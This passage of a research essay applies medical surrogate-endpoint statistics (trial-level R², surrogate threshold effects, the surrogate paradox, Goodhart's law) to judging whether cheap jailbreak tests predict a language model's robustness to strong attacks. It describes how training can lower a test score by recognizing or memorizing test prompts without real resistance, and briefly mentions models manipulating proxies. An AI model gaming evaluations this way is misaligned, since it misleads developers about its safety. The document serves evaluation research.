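Yᵢⱼ = nᵢ + ΔYᵢ × Zᵢⱼ + error

Here mᵢ and nᵢ are the average levels without treatment. A patient's two errors may be correlated, which is the individual-level association described in the previous section. At the upper level, researchers treat each trial's effects as a draw from a joint normal distribution and estimate how closely ΔY follows ΔS across trials. *Informed decision-making* reports that fitting both levels at once was computationally burdensome, so researchers came to prefer estimating the effects first and relating them afterward.

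Two large ovarian cancer trials show why one treatment's effects on the proxy and the target are not enough to predict another's. The trials tested adding adriamycin to two other drugs. The proxy was the logarithm of the time until the cancer progressed, and the target was the logarithm of survival time. Among patients on the same treatment, the two had a correlation of 0.944 (confidence interval 0.94 to 0.95). Adriamycin improved the proxy by 0.228 and the target by 0.149, a ratio of 0.65. Predicting the next drug's effect on survival by multiplying its effect on progression by 0.65 requires assuming that every drug's pair of effects lies on one straight line through zero, and the high correlation among patients is no evidence for that assumption.

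Buyse and colleagues had only four pairs even after adding two smaller trials, so they treated each hospital in the two large trials as a separate unit, which raised the number to 50. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, on childhood leukemia, divides two trials into 28 regional groups. Dividing trials this way produces more pairs without adding treatments. A developer could similarly split one training change's effects into eleven pairs, one for each kind of harm. Those pairs might show that S and Y improve on the same kinds of harm, but they would reveal little about a different training method.

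The usual summary of the upper level is the trial-level R²:

R² = Cov(ΔS, ΔY)² / (Var(ΔS) × Var(ΔY))

The variances and covariance describe the true effects across interventions. R² is the share of the variation in ΔY that a straight line based on ΔS accounts for. It ranges from 0, where the line does not help predict ΔY, to 1, where it predicts ΔY exactly.

Researchers sometimes correlate average outcomes, such as median survival, when they should correlate treatment effects. Belin and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of progression-free survival and found that 39 correlated average outcomes, though some of these also looked at treatment effects. Beyer and colleagues did something similar when they correlated different models' scores.

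### When the two kinds of association disagree

In breast cancer, pathological complete response is a proxy that predicts outcomes well for individual patients but predicts the effects of treatments poorly. A patient has this response if she takes drugs before surgery and the tissue then removed contains no remaining tumor. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares this proxy with disease-free survival in patients who have drug treatment after surgery.

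| Proxy | Target | Association among patients | Trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response | Event-free survival | 56% lower rate of events with a complete response | 0.03 (0 to 0.25), from 12 trials |
| Disease-free survival | Overall survival | Correlation of 0.90 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1), from 8 trials |

Patients with a complete response did much better, but treatments that produced more complete responses did not predictably extend event-free survival. As in the hematocrit trial, patients who were less ill to begin with may have done better on both measures.

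Doctors may also have weakened the trial-level relation by acting on the proxy. If they give stronger treatment to patients who still have a tumor after the first drugs, those patients may end up doing as well as the others. A developer would create the same problem by patching the model after a bad score on the proxy test but before running the strong attacks, so ΔS and ΔY have to come from the same version of the model.

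Schultzberg uses two constructions to prove that neither kind of surrogacy guarantees the other. In one, Y equals a multiple of S plus random variation in every intervention, so the treatment can affect Y only by changing S. The multiple differs between interventions, and the following four are equally common.

| Effect on S | Change in Y per unit of S | Effect on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
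| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Prentice's fourth condition holds exactly within each intervention, because once S is known, the treatment adds no information about Y. But Y is equally likely to rise or fall whether the effect on S is 1 or 2, and the trial-level R² is 0.

Conversely, suppose each intervention adds some amount to S and the same amount to Y, and all other variation in S is independent of the variation in Y. Then ΔY always equals ΔS, and R² is 1. But Prentice's condition fails, because a treated and an untreated individual with the same S still differ in expected Y. A cheap jailbreak test that tracks only a model's overall caution could behave this way.

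### The smallest proxy effect worth acting on

A developer can't determine from a high R² alone how far S has to fall before Y has probably fallen too. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (Sofeu and Rondeau, 2020) recounts two objections by Gail and colleagues to relying on R² alone. The first is that nobody has a clear reason for choosing any particular cutoff below 1. The second is that unless R² is exactly 1, a new trial that measures only the surrogate leaves some uncertainty about the target effect however many patients it enrolls, whereas a trial that measures the target directly can keep reducing its uncertainty by enrolling more.

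Researchers use cutoffs anyway. Belin and colleagues counted an R² of at least 0.6 as support for a surrogate. Germany's health technology institute, IQWiG, is stricter. According to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis for the predictive value*, it accepts a surrogate when the lower confidence limit of the trial-level correlation is above 0.85, and draws no conclusion from a surrogate when the upper limit is below 0.7. For surrogates in between, it recommends the surrogate threshold effect, which Burzykowski and Buyse introduced.

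The threshold is the smallest effect on the proxy from which one can predict a beneficial effect on the target. For jailbreak tests, it is easier to work with the falls in S and Y. Suppose that past interventions follow the line

predicted fall in Y = a + b × (fall in S)

with b above zero, and that actual falls in Y scatter around the prediction in a normal distribution with variance v. The risk that Y has not fallen at all is then at most α if

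fall in S ≥ (z√v − a) / b

where z is 1.645 for a risk of 5% and 1.28 for a risk of 10%. The right-hand side is the surrogate threshold effect. It is lower when Y responds strongly to S and higher when the scatter is wide.

Schultzberg gives the example of an imaginary customer-support chatbot whose developer has a cheap evaluation with an R² of 0.6. If the developer accepts a 10% risk, a change has to raise the evaluation score by 2.94 percentage points to justify releasing it without a test on real users. The threshold would be 4.84 points with an R² of 0.3 and 1.85 points with an R² of 0.9. At 0.6, only 14% of changes meet the threshold, another 6% score badly enough to reject outright, and the remaining 80% still need the test on real users. So even with a proxy that meets the 0.6 standard, a developer may be able to decide on only a fifth of changes without that test.

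The threshold also depends on how precisely the developer measures the new change. In the chatbot example, doubling the standard error of the evaluation from 1 to 2 points raises the threshold from 2.94 to 5.18 points. *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer* gives a medical example, in which a treatment must cut the rate of recurrence or death by about 54% in a small trial to predict longer survival, but by only about 34% in a large one. The researchers checked their equations by leaving out each trial in turn, and the observed effect on survival in the omitted trial always fell within the predicted range.

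*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* calculates the same kind of threshold separately for different groups of patients. A developer could similarly set one threshold for weapons requests and another for hate speech.

### An invented example with eight training changes

In this invented example, a base model has S of 20% on a cheap test and Y of 80% under strong attack. A developer applies eight training changes separately to that base model and measures both scores for each. Four changes train the model to refuse plain harmful requests, and four use adversarial training.

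| Change | Method | Fall in S (points) | Fall in Y (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| B | Adversarial | 4 | 10 |
| C | Refusal | 6 | 3 |
| D | Adversarial | 8 | 17 |
| E | Refusal | 10 | 7 |
| F | Adversarial | 12 | 28 |
| G | Refusal | 14 | 18 |
| H | Adversarial | 16 | 31 |

The best-fitting line is

predicted fall in Y = −4 + 2 × (fall in S)

R² is 0.71, and the actual falls in Y scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 6.8 points. For a 5% risk, the formula gives a threshold of (1.645 × 6.8 + 4) / 2, or 7.6 points. That assumes the developer knows the line exactly, but it is estimated from only eight changes. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the threshold to 9.0 points.

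If a ninth change lowers S by 12 points, the predicted fall in Y is 20 points, with a 90% prediction interval of about 6 to 34. If it lowers S by only 5 points, the predicted fall is 6 points, with an interval from −9 to 21, so Y may well have risen. The 95% confidence interval for R² runs from about 0.11 to 0.94, so the proxy could be anything from nearly useless to excellent.

### How noise hides a relation or creates one

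The developer never sees the true effects, only estimates from a limited number of requests. If the errors in the S and Y estimates are independent, they leave the covariance between the two effects unchanged on average but add to both variances. Since R² has the variances in its denominator, the observed value is too low:

observed R² = κₛ × κᵧ × true R²

Each κ is a reliability, the share of the variance in the estimated effects that comes from real differences between interventions:

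κ = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

In Schultzberg's chatbot example, the true effects on the evaluation have a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 1, which gives a reliability of 0.8. For the outcome among real users, both variances are 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 therefore appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.24, so a developer might discard a useful proxy.

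Subtracting the known error variances before calculating R² corrects this. In the example, the observed variances are 5 and 0.18, and the squared covariance is 0.216, so the uncorrected R² is 0.216 / (5 × 0.18), or 0.24. Subtracting the error variances leaves 4 and 0.09, so the corrected R² is 0.216 / (4 × 0.09), or 0.6.

If the developer in the invented jailbreak example used 300 requests for S and a separate 300 for Y, sampling error would account for about 13% of the variance in the S effects and 5% of the variance in the Y effects. Correcting for it would raise R² from 0.71 to 0.86. Errors in the base model's own scores don't affect R², because they shift all eight pairs by the same amount. But they do move the line up or down, which also moves the threshold, so the developer should measure the base model especially carefully.

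The correction works well on average but not always in a single dataset. Schultzberg simulated sets of 200 interventions with a true R² of 0.5 and as much error as real variation. The uncorrected estimates averaged 0.13 and the corrected ones 0.53, but individual corrected estimates were typically off by about 0.17.

Many medical studies make no such correction. In Belin and colleagues' review, 44 of the 49 studies that reported an R² for treatment effects used ordinary weighted regression, which treats the effect on the proxy as if researchers knew it exactly. *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) compared this approach with models that allow for error in both effects. The average predictions were almost equally good, but ignoring the error could make them look more certain than they were.

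Noise can also make a proxy look better than it is when the errors in S and Y are correlated. *Bias in Meta-Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (Long, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines late-stage diagnoses as a proxy for cancer deaths. Most people who die of cancer in its simulated trials had a late-stage diagnosis, so a group that happens to have fewer late-stage cancers will usually have fewer deaths too. The researchers simulated sets of ten trials, each with 20,000 people per group, in which screening had no effect on either outcome. A standard regression found a statistically significant relation in 94% of the sets. In simulated trials with real but unrelated effects, the rate of false findings fell from 17% to 7% as group size increased from 20,000 to 100,000 people.

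Jailbreak tests can have the same error if S and Y use the same requests. If the test set happens to contain many requests on which a training change worked well, both effects will look larger than they are. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the estimated R² from about 0.6 to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98. Using different requests for the two tests removes this source of correlation, but errors from a shared judge remain.

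Developers can also distort the estimate by running strong attacks only on changes that did well on the cheap test. These changes have similar values of ΔS, so the observed variance is sometimes smaller than the error variance the correction subtracts. The corrected variance is then negative, and the standard fix can produce an R² of 1. In an example from Schultzberg, this happens when the true R² is 0.6.

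### Which interventions belong together

Any prediction from past interventions assumes that the new one follows the same relation. Schultzberg expresses this as the assumption that the past and new interventions are random draws from a single class, which he calls the strongest assumption in his paper.

Combining intervention classes can produce a high R² even when the effects on S and Y are unrelated within each class. Suppose the average effect on both S and Y is −3 in one class and +3 in another. Within each class, the two effects vary independently with a variance of 1, so R² is 0 in both. If the classes are equally common, each class average lies 3 units from the overall average, so combining the classes raises each variance from 1 to 10 and the covariance from 0 to 9. The combined R² is 9² / (10 × 10), or 0.81.

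The first class might be training for helpfulness, which tends to weaken a model's defenses, and the second might be safety training. The cheap test would then show which kind of training a model had received, which the developer already knew. It could not show which of two rounds of safety training worked better. Schultzberg describes comparisons between whole models, like those Beyer and colleagues made, as the extreme case of this problem.

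Combining classes can also lead to bad decisions when one class has a real relation. In a simulation, Schultzberg combined a class with an R² of 0.72 and one with an R² of 0.02 and got an R² of 0.27, which describes neither class. A rule designed to keep harmful releases below 5% let through 10.6% when applied to the weaker class.

The relation between treatment effects on two outcomes can weaken over time even if researchers keep measuring the same outcomes. In advanced colorectal cancer, the 2022 review by Buyse and colleagues cites an early analysis of ten trials in which effects on progression-free survival predicted effects on overall survival with an R² of 0.98. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that patients now have more effective treatments after their cancer progresses, so a drug's effect on progression is less predictive of its effect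 on overall survival.

Schultzberg tried the full method on data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines on randomly assigned readers. He used 183 of these tests and treated the change from one headline to another as the intervention. The proxy was a language model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how clearly a headline conveyed what the reader would get. The target was the share of readers who clicked. The reliabilities were high, at 0.93 for the proxy and 0.74 for the target, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. A new headline would have had to score 134 points higher than the old one to pass the threshold for a 10% risk, which is more than the scale allows.

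This example shows that a developer can measure a proxy very precisely and still learn almost nothing about the target. Schultzberg chose it partly because a clear headline may give readers less reason to click, so it doesn't show that language-model ratings are generally poor proxies. The headlines fell into ten classes with 9 to 27 tests each, too few to tell whether the ratings worked for some kinds of headline change.

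### Modeling a relation that differs between classes

Fitting a separate line to each class avoids misleading combinations but leaves little data for each line. Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships*, describe two compromises. They start from a model by Daniels and Hughes, in which the true effects in class j follow

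ΔY = λ₀ⱼ + λ₁ⱼ × ΔS + deviation

A good surrogate has a slope λ₁ that is clearly different from zero, an intercept λ₀ close to zero and small deviations. An intercept of zero means a treatment with no effect on the proxy should have no effect on the target.

Under full exchangeability, Papanikos and colleagues assume that the slopes of all classes come from one normal distribution and the intercepts from another. The model estimates these distributions together with each class's line, which pulls the lines toward the average, especially for classes with few trials. Under partial exchangeability, there is also some probability that a class's slope is unrelated to the others, and the data can raise or lower that probability.

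They applied the models to 35 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, again using progression-free survival as the proxy for overall survival. The ranges in the table are 95% credible intervals.

| Drug class | Trials | Slope, fitted separately | Slope, full exchangeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 15 | 0.32 (0.09 to 0.55) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.53) |
| Anti-EGFR drugs, which block a growth signal | 9 | 0.13 (−0.54 to 1.03) | 0.27 (−0.16 to 0.64) |
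| Anti-angiogenic drugs, which block new blood vessels | 11 | 0.48 (0.17 to 0.80) | 0.41 (0.16 to 0.69) |

Sharing information halved the width of the interval for anti-EGFR drugs, but the interval still included zero. The researchers could therefore accept the proxy for the other two drug classes but not for anti-EGFR drugs.

Sharing information across classes helps more when a class has very little data. In one set of simulations, separate fitting detected a strong relation in a class of four trials only 6% of the time, compared with 82% under full exchangeability. But sharing can also distort the estimate for a class that really differs. In an analysis that used tumor shrinkage to predict progression-free survival, anti-angiogenic drugs had a much steeper slope than the other classes. Pulling that slope toward the average increased the typical prediction error for those drugs from 0.145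 to 0.206. Partial exchangeability did no better there, perhaps because it still assumed that the intercepts were related. It did give the most accurate slopes in simulations where one class differed sharply from the rest.

The eight invented training changes also look different once the developer separates them by method. All four refusal changes lie below the combined line and all four adversarial ones lie above it. Separate lines give

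refusal training: predicted fall in Y = −6.3 + 1.6 × (fall in S)

adversarial training: predicted fall in Y = 3.0 + 1.85 × (fall in S)

The same 9-point fall in S predicts a fall in Y of about 8 points with refusal training and 20 points with adversarial training. The threshold for refusal training is still about 9.0 points, but for adversarial training it drops to about 3.4, slightly below the smallest fall the developer observed. Using the combined line would lead the developer to overestimate the effect of every refusal change and to run strong attacks on some adversarial changes unnecessarily. But each separate line is fitted to only four changes, so one unusual result could shift it substantially.

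If the ninth change uses a new method, neither line applies. Under full exchangeability, the developer could treat the new method's slope as another draw from the distribution that produced the first two. But two slopes are almost no evidence of how much slopes vary between methods, so the prediction would depend mostly on what the developer had already assumed about that variation.

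## How an intervention can improve the proxy and miss the target

Past results are little help with a new training method unless the developer knows why the proxy S and the target Y moved together before. They can stop moving together in two ways, and each needs a different check. An empty proxy gain is an improvement in S that doesn't improve Y. A bypass is an effect of the training method on Y that doesn't depend on the change in S. A bypass can be helpful or harmful, and it can occur even when there is no empty proxy gain.

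### Four causal diagrams

In 1996, Fleming and DeMets drew four diagrams showing how a biomarker can fail as a stand-in for patients' health. Fleming explained them in his Institute of Medicine talk.

| Diagram | Causal structure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | The disease affects the biomarker and the outcome separately, and the biomarker doesn't affect the outcome | Empty proxy gain |
| B | The disease affects the outcome by several routes, and the treatment acts only on the one that includes the biomarker | A benefit smaller than the biomarker suggests |
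| C | The treatment acts only on routes that don't include the biomarker | A helpful bypass |
| D | The treatment also affects the outcome in ways unrelated to the disease | A bypass, often harmful |

The CD4 count in pregnant women with HIV fits diagram A, and gamma interferon, which prevented infections without improving bacterial killing, fits diagram C. Fleming notes that a biomarker that fits diagram A can still help doctors diagnose a disease or predict its course, as PSA does in prostate cancer. Similarly, a quick jailbreak test can rank existing models well even if lowering its score directly would not make a model more robust.

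His example of vancomycin-resistant enterococci fits both diagrams B and D. These bacteria live in the gut and can cause bloodstream infections. A trial that counted those infections would need more than 1,000 patients, so researchers considered checking whether a drug cleared the bacteria from the gut instead. But the bacteria also live on the skin, where the drug might not reach them (B). The drug might also suppress the immune system or disturb other gut bacteria, which would let different microbes cause infections (D). A patient whose gut test is negative may still carry the bacteria at levels too low to detect, much as a model that scores zero on a short jailbreak test may still give some harmful answers.

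A harmful effect that bypasses the proxy can go unnoticed if a helpful one cancels it out. Fleming imagines a diabetes drug that cuts heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20%, exactly as its effect on blood sugar predicts. The drug might still harm the heart in one way and protect it in another, but a trial wouldn't show this because it measures only the net effect. A similar drug without the protective effect would do worse than predicted.

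Buyse and colleagues distinguish treatments whose effect on survival passes through the proxy entirely, partly or not at all. Strictly, changes to a model's jailbreak robustness belong in the last group, because a test score has no effect on attackers, whereas high blood pressure itself damages arteries. S and Y are two measurements of the same model, and they move together when some property of the model affects both. An effect on Y therefore counts as "passing through" S if it comes from a change in the model that also shows up in S. A bypass is a change that affects Y but not S.

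### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, described how a treatment can make the target worse even though it improves the proxy and a better proxy leads to a better target. They named this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even when the proxy meets formal definitions of a surrogate, including that of a principal surrogate. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the drugs for extra heartbeats as an example.

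The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified three conditions, at least one of which must hold for the paradox to occur. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents them as questions for researchers to ask about a proposed surrogate:

1. Opposing direct effect: might the treatment harm the target by a route that doesn't include the proxy?
2. Confounding: might the proxy and the target go together because something else affects both?
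3. Failure of transitivity: might the treatment change the proxy in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

If the answer to all three is "probably not", researchers can have more confidence in the proxy, though this is a subjective judgment.

Under the first condition, the intervention harms Y through a path that bypasses S. Under the second, improving S may have no effect on Y. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* also attributes the paradox to unmeasured confounding. It adds that researchers can't exclude the paradox just because improving S improves Y on average, but they can if that effect is large enough.

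The third condition is the least intuitive. Suppose a blood-pressure drug is tested on two groups of 100 people, and doctors can't tell which group a person belongs to. Blood pressure affects the risk of stroke only in group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure without the drug | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| High blood pressure with the drug | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Stroke risk with normal blood pressure | 10% | 10% | |
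| Stroke risk with high blood pressure | 10% | 50% | |
| Strokes without the drug | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Strokes with the drug | 10 | 38 | 48 |

Without the drug, 30% of people with high blood pressure have a stroke, compared with 10% of the rest. That difference is a real average effect of high blood pressure, not confounding. Since 20 fewer people have high blood pressure on the drug, researchers would predict four fewer strokes, but there are eight more, even though the drug affects strokes only through blood pressure. In Group 1, the drug made high blood pressure much less common but prevented no strokes. This hid a smaller rise in high blood pressure among the people in whom it could cause strokes.

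Similarly, safety training might teach a model to refuse the plain versions of harmful requests that strong attackers can still jailbreak. It might also make the model slightly less cautious on harmful requests where its caution had been stopping those attackers.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three statistical conditions that together rule out the paradox. They are essentially the ones that keep the proportion explained between 0 and 1, except that the treatment must not worsen the proxy anywhere in its range of values, whereas the original condition only requires that it not worsen the proxy on average.

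The blood-pressure example violates the condition that treated people do no worse than untreated people with the same proxy value. Among people with high blood pressure, 45% of those treated have a stroke, compared with 30% of those untreated. But researchers can detect this only by counting strokes among treated people, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary. Even when all three conditions hold, they guarantee only that the target doesn't get worse, so most of the gain in the proxy could still come with no gain in the target.

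### A model with two ways to lower the score

An invented model shows how these failures could arise in jailbreak testing. Let L be a language model's general resistance to harmful requests, and let G be its recognition of the cheap test's own prompts. In percentage points,

S = 40 − L − G

Y = 90 − 2L

Both L and G start at zero, so S is 40% and Y is 90%. A developer might make any of these changes:

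| Change | Effect on S | Effect on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Raise L by 10 | −10 | −20 |
| Raise G by 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Raise G by 10 while L falls by 5 | −5 | +10 |

Raising L makes the model more robust, while raising G alone only lowers S. When G rises and L falls, the lost resistance raises S by 5 points, but better recognition of test prompts lowers it by 10. The developer sees a net improvement of 5 points even though strong attacks now succeed on every request. This reversal involves no bypass, because L, the only variable that affects Y, also affects S.

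To include a bypass, the model needs a term that appears only in Y. Let B be weakness to a kind of attack that the cheap test never uses, so that Y = 90 − 2L + B. A training change that raises L by 10 and B by 25 lowers S by 10 and raises Y by 5. The whole improvement in S comes from better general resistance, so it would remain if the developer rewrote the cheap test's prompts, whereas an improvement caused by G would disappear. The developer would discover the rise in B only by running the other kind of attack. The safety training that made Qwen3 4B more vulnerable to GCG may be a real example, since the results of the JailBroken attack showed no sign of the added vulnerability.

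Suppose the developer's past changes all raised only L. Each one-point fall in S came with a two-point fall in Y, so the trial-level R² is 1 and the line passes through zero. The surrogate threshold effect is also zero, so any fall in S predicts a fall in Y. More changes of the same kind would only make the developer more confident. But if the next change raised G by 10 and so lowered S by 10, the data would predict a 20-point fall in Y that wouldn't happen.

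An R² of 1 doesn't even show that G stayed constant. If every past change raised L and G equally, S and Y would always have fallen by the same amount, and the points would again lie exactly on a line. If the changes in L and G varied independently, then

R² = Var(change in L) / (Var(change in L) + Var(change in G))

An R² of 0.9 would therefore mean that 90% of the variation in past proxy effects came from general resistance. That percentage depends on what developers did before, and it can change as soon as they start training on S.

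A wider variety of past changes would make the evidence stronger, though not conclusive. In the discussion after his talk, Fleming agreed that consistent results from many classes of treatment with different mechanisms would support a biomarker. But he said cholesterol appeared to have that support until researchers saw the effects of torcetrapib.

### Why optimization favors the cheaper route

A point of L and a point of G lower S equally, so a training process that only minimizes S will raise whichever takes less effort. Suppose a point of L takes four units of training effort and a point of G takes one. With 40 units, the developer could raise L by 10, lowering S to 30% and Y to 70%. Spending the same effort on G would lower S to zero but leave Y at 90%. Judged by S alone, the second result looks far better. If L never falls, an S of zero can occur with any Y from 10% to 90%, depending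 on how much of the drop in S came from L and how much from G.

This can happen without the developer intending it. If memorizing the wording of 300 requests takes fewer training updates than learning to recognize harm in general, an algorithm that optimizes the score will tend to produce memorization.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when an evaluator can keep people from raising their scores without improving what the scores are meant to measure. In its example, a teacher grades students on an exam and homework, and a student can study, cheat on the exam or copy the homework. If the student can replace an hour of studying with less than an hour of cheating and copying and get the same marks, no grading scheme that rewards higher marks will make studying the best choice, because the student can earn those marks in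 less time however the teacher weights the exam and homework.

Raising the pass mark may not help either. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) studies people who can either improve or manipulate their way past a threshold. The overall pattern of behavior depends on how much effort each option takes and how effective it is, while moving the threshold only changes which people choose each one. People just below the threshold prefer manipulation, even though its outcome is uncertain, because improvement is certain but takes more effort. By analogy, a developer who requires a lower S before release doesn't make L easier than G.

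### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Suppose that L and G are independent and normally distributed with equal variance across a developer's checkpoints. A checkpoint whose S is 10 points below average will have an L only about 5 points above average, so its Y will improve, but it will be about 10 points lower rather than 20. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows how large the errors tend to be can adjust for them.

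Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the proxy beyond the range where people observed its relationship to the target. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. In the jailbreak model, L might be easy to raise by 10 points but almost impossible to raise further. S could then fall below 30% only through G, and data from models with S above 30% would not show this.

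Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the target. For instance, a teacher who alters students' grades doesn't help them learn. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models: longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it more informative. Raising G is the same kind of intervention.

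Manheim and Garrabrant also include a case in which the correlation falls but nothing has necessarily gone wrong. If a teacher improves every student's general test-taking skills, scores on two tests may become less correlated, because students now differ less in the skill that both tests measure. Likewise, if safety training brings every model to a similarly high L, the remaining differences in S will mostly reflect G. S will then predict Y poorly among those models, even though the training that lowered S made all of them safer.

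Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. In the usual story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. Attackers who know which prompts developers test can concentrate on other prompts, which makes S less informative even if the model doesn't change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term for a model that actively manipulates the proxy. The researchers didn't expect this in their 2022 experiments because their models weren't capable enough.

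A low S alongside a high Y could result from any of the four variants. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of language-model evaluation, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against inferring a variant from such a pattern without evidence of the mechanism. A harmful bypass can produce the same pattern even when no one optimizes the proxy. Encainide and flecainide, for example, would presumably have been just as deadly if doctors had prescribed them for some other reason.

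### When pressure on a proxy does no harm

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a proxy as the sum of the goal and a discrepancy. It represents optimization by looking only at cases with higher and higher proxy scores. In the jailbreak model, the goal is L, the discrepancy is G, and the proxy score, L + G, is the fall in S. The paper distinguishes four outcomes.

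| Outcome | What happens as the proxy score rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The goal approaches its maximum, and the proxy still correlates with it |
| Benign | The goal approaches its maximum, but the correlation among the top cases fades to zero |
| Weak | The goal stays below some limit short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

If L and G are normally distributed, with variances a and b and covariance c, then for large falls in S

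expected L ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × (fall in S)

When L and G are independent, the multiplier is a / (a + b), the same share that gave R² earlier. When L varies more than G, the multiplier is always positive, so selecting for a lower S raises L on average. In this benign case, the correlation fades because the top candidates have almost the same score, and the small differences between them are weak evidence about L. A developer therefore can't conclude that selecting by S was a mistake just because S barely predicts Y among the best checkpoints.

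A better score on the cheap test can predict lower general resistance if G varies more than L and tends to rise when L falls. With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, the multiplier is −1/6, so a checkpoint that scores 6 points better on the cheap test has, on average, 1 point less general resistance.

Optimizing the proxy is also riskier when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which large discrepancies tend to occur when the goal is low, and selecting for the proxy drives the goal toward zero. In that example, the goal falls faster when the tail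 is lighter, so tail thickness alone isn't enough to judge the danger.

Suppose a developer's candidate models differ in L by at most 10 points and hardly at all in G, except that one in a thousand has learned a quirk of the test that raises its G by 30. The chance that at least one candidate has the quirk is only 1% among ten candidates, but 63% among 1,000. With ten candidates, the lowest S will therefore almost always belong to a model with a high L. If any candidate does have the quirk, it will have a lower S than all those without it, however low its L. Searching more widely can therefore leave the developer with a less robust model.

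This theory is only a rough guide to jailbreak testing. An attack success rate can't fall below zero, so results that assume the proxy score can rise without limit don't strictly apply. Majka and El-Mhamdi also leave malicious actors out of their analysis, and nobody seems to have measured how G is distributed across training changes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers can't predict when further optimization will start to do harm. That seems right when they know little about the proxy's errors, though they can still measure Y during training and stop once it worsens. The paper also argues that the strong form is plausibly the default, but this goes beyond what the mathematics shows, since the outcome depends on those same unknown errors.

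### Proxies that share the target's causes

Optimizing a proxy can also help, if most practical ways of improving it also improve the target. A student who can't cheat will probably study for the exam, and a drug can't preserve kidney function without delaying kidney failure. A jailbreak test might work the same way if its prompts were so varied that a model could only resist them all by learning to recognize harm in general.

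*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) shows that the proxy doesn't even have to cause the target. Its example uses abstract variables, which can stand for study, skill and a test score. Study increases skill, and skill increases the score. People can also raise the score directly, without improving their skill. When they are rewarded only for the score, their choice depends on how the effort of studying and the effort of raising the score directly interact in the paper's cost function. The figures below use invented values for that function.

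| Doing both together | Change in score | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|
| Costs less than doing them separately | +2 | +1 |
| Costs the same | +1 | 0 |
| Costs more | +2 | −1 |

The test and the reward are the same in every row, but people become more skilled in the first row and less skilled in the last. A developer can't tell from a test's design alone whether training on it will help.

Combining tests can make real improvement the fastest way to raise a score. In a version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, an hour of studying adds two marks each to the exam and the homework, while an hour of cheating adds three marks to the exam alone and an hour of copying adds three to the homework alone. Cheating is the fastest way to raise the exam mark, but if both marks count equally, studying adds four marks an hour to the total, while cheating or copying adds three.

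A developer could also combine several low-compute jailbreak tests, so that general resistance improves every score while recognizing one test's prompts improves only that test's score. The tests would need to use different requests as well as different attacks. Beyer and colleagues ran direct prompting, prefilling and the embedding-space attack on the same 300 requests, so a model that had memorized those requests might do better on all three.

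Improvement also becomes more worthwhile if it lasts. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models people who face a series of tests and keep part of any real improvement from one to the next. They never choose improvement if

(1 − βγ) × c⁺ > c⁻

where c⁺ is the cost of a unit of improvement and c⁻ is the cost of a unit of gaming. The numbers β and γ, both below 1, represent how farsighted people are and how much of their improvement they keep. If improvement costs four times as much as gaming, it can be worthwhile only when βγ is at least 0.75. A training algorithm that minimizes today's score has no such foresight. The developer would have to supply it, for example by changing the test prompts during training so that memorizing them stops paying off.

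To do any of this, the developer has to know what affects Y. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that reliably encourages improvement is at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which. In their example, a company hires programmers partly for their contributions to open-source software. Contributing may make people better programmers, or better programmers may simply contribute more, and either would produce a correlation. To find out, the company would have to get some people to contribute more and see whether their programming improved. A developer can run the equivalent experiment by lowering S in several ways and measuring how Y changes each time.

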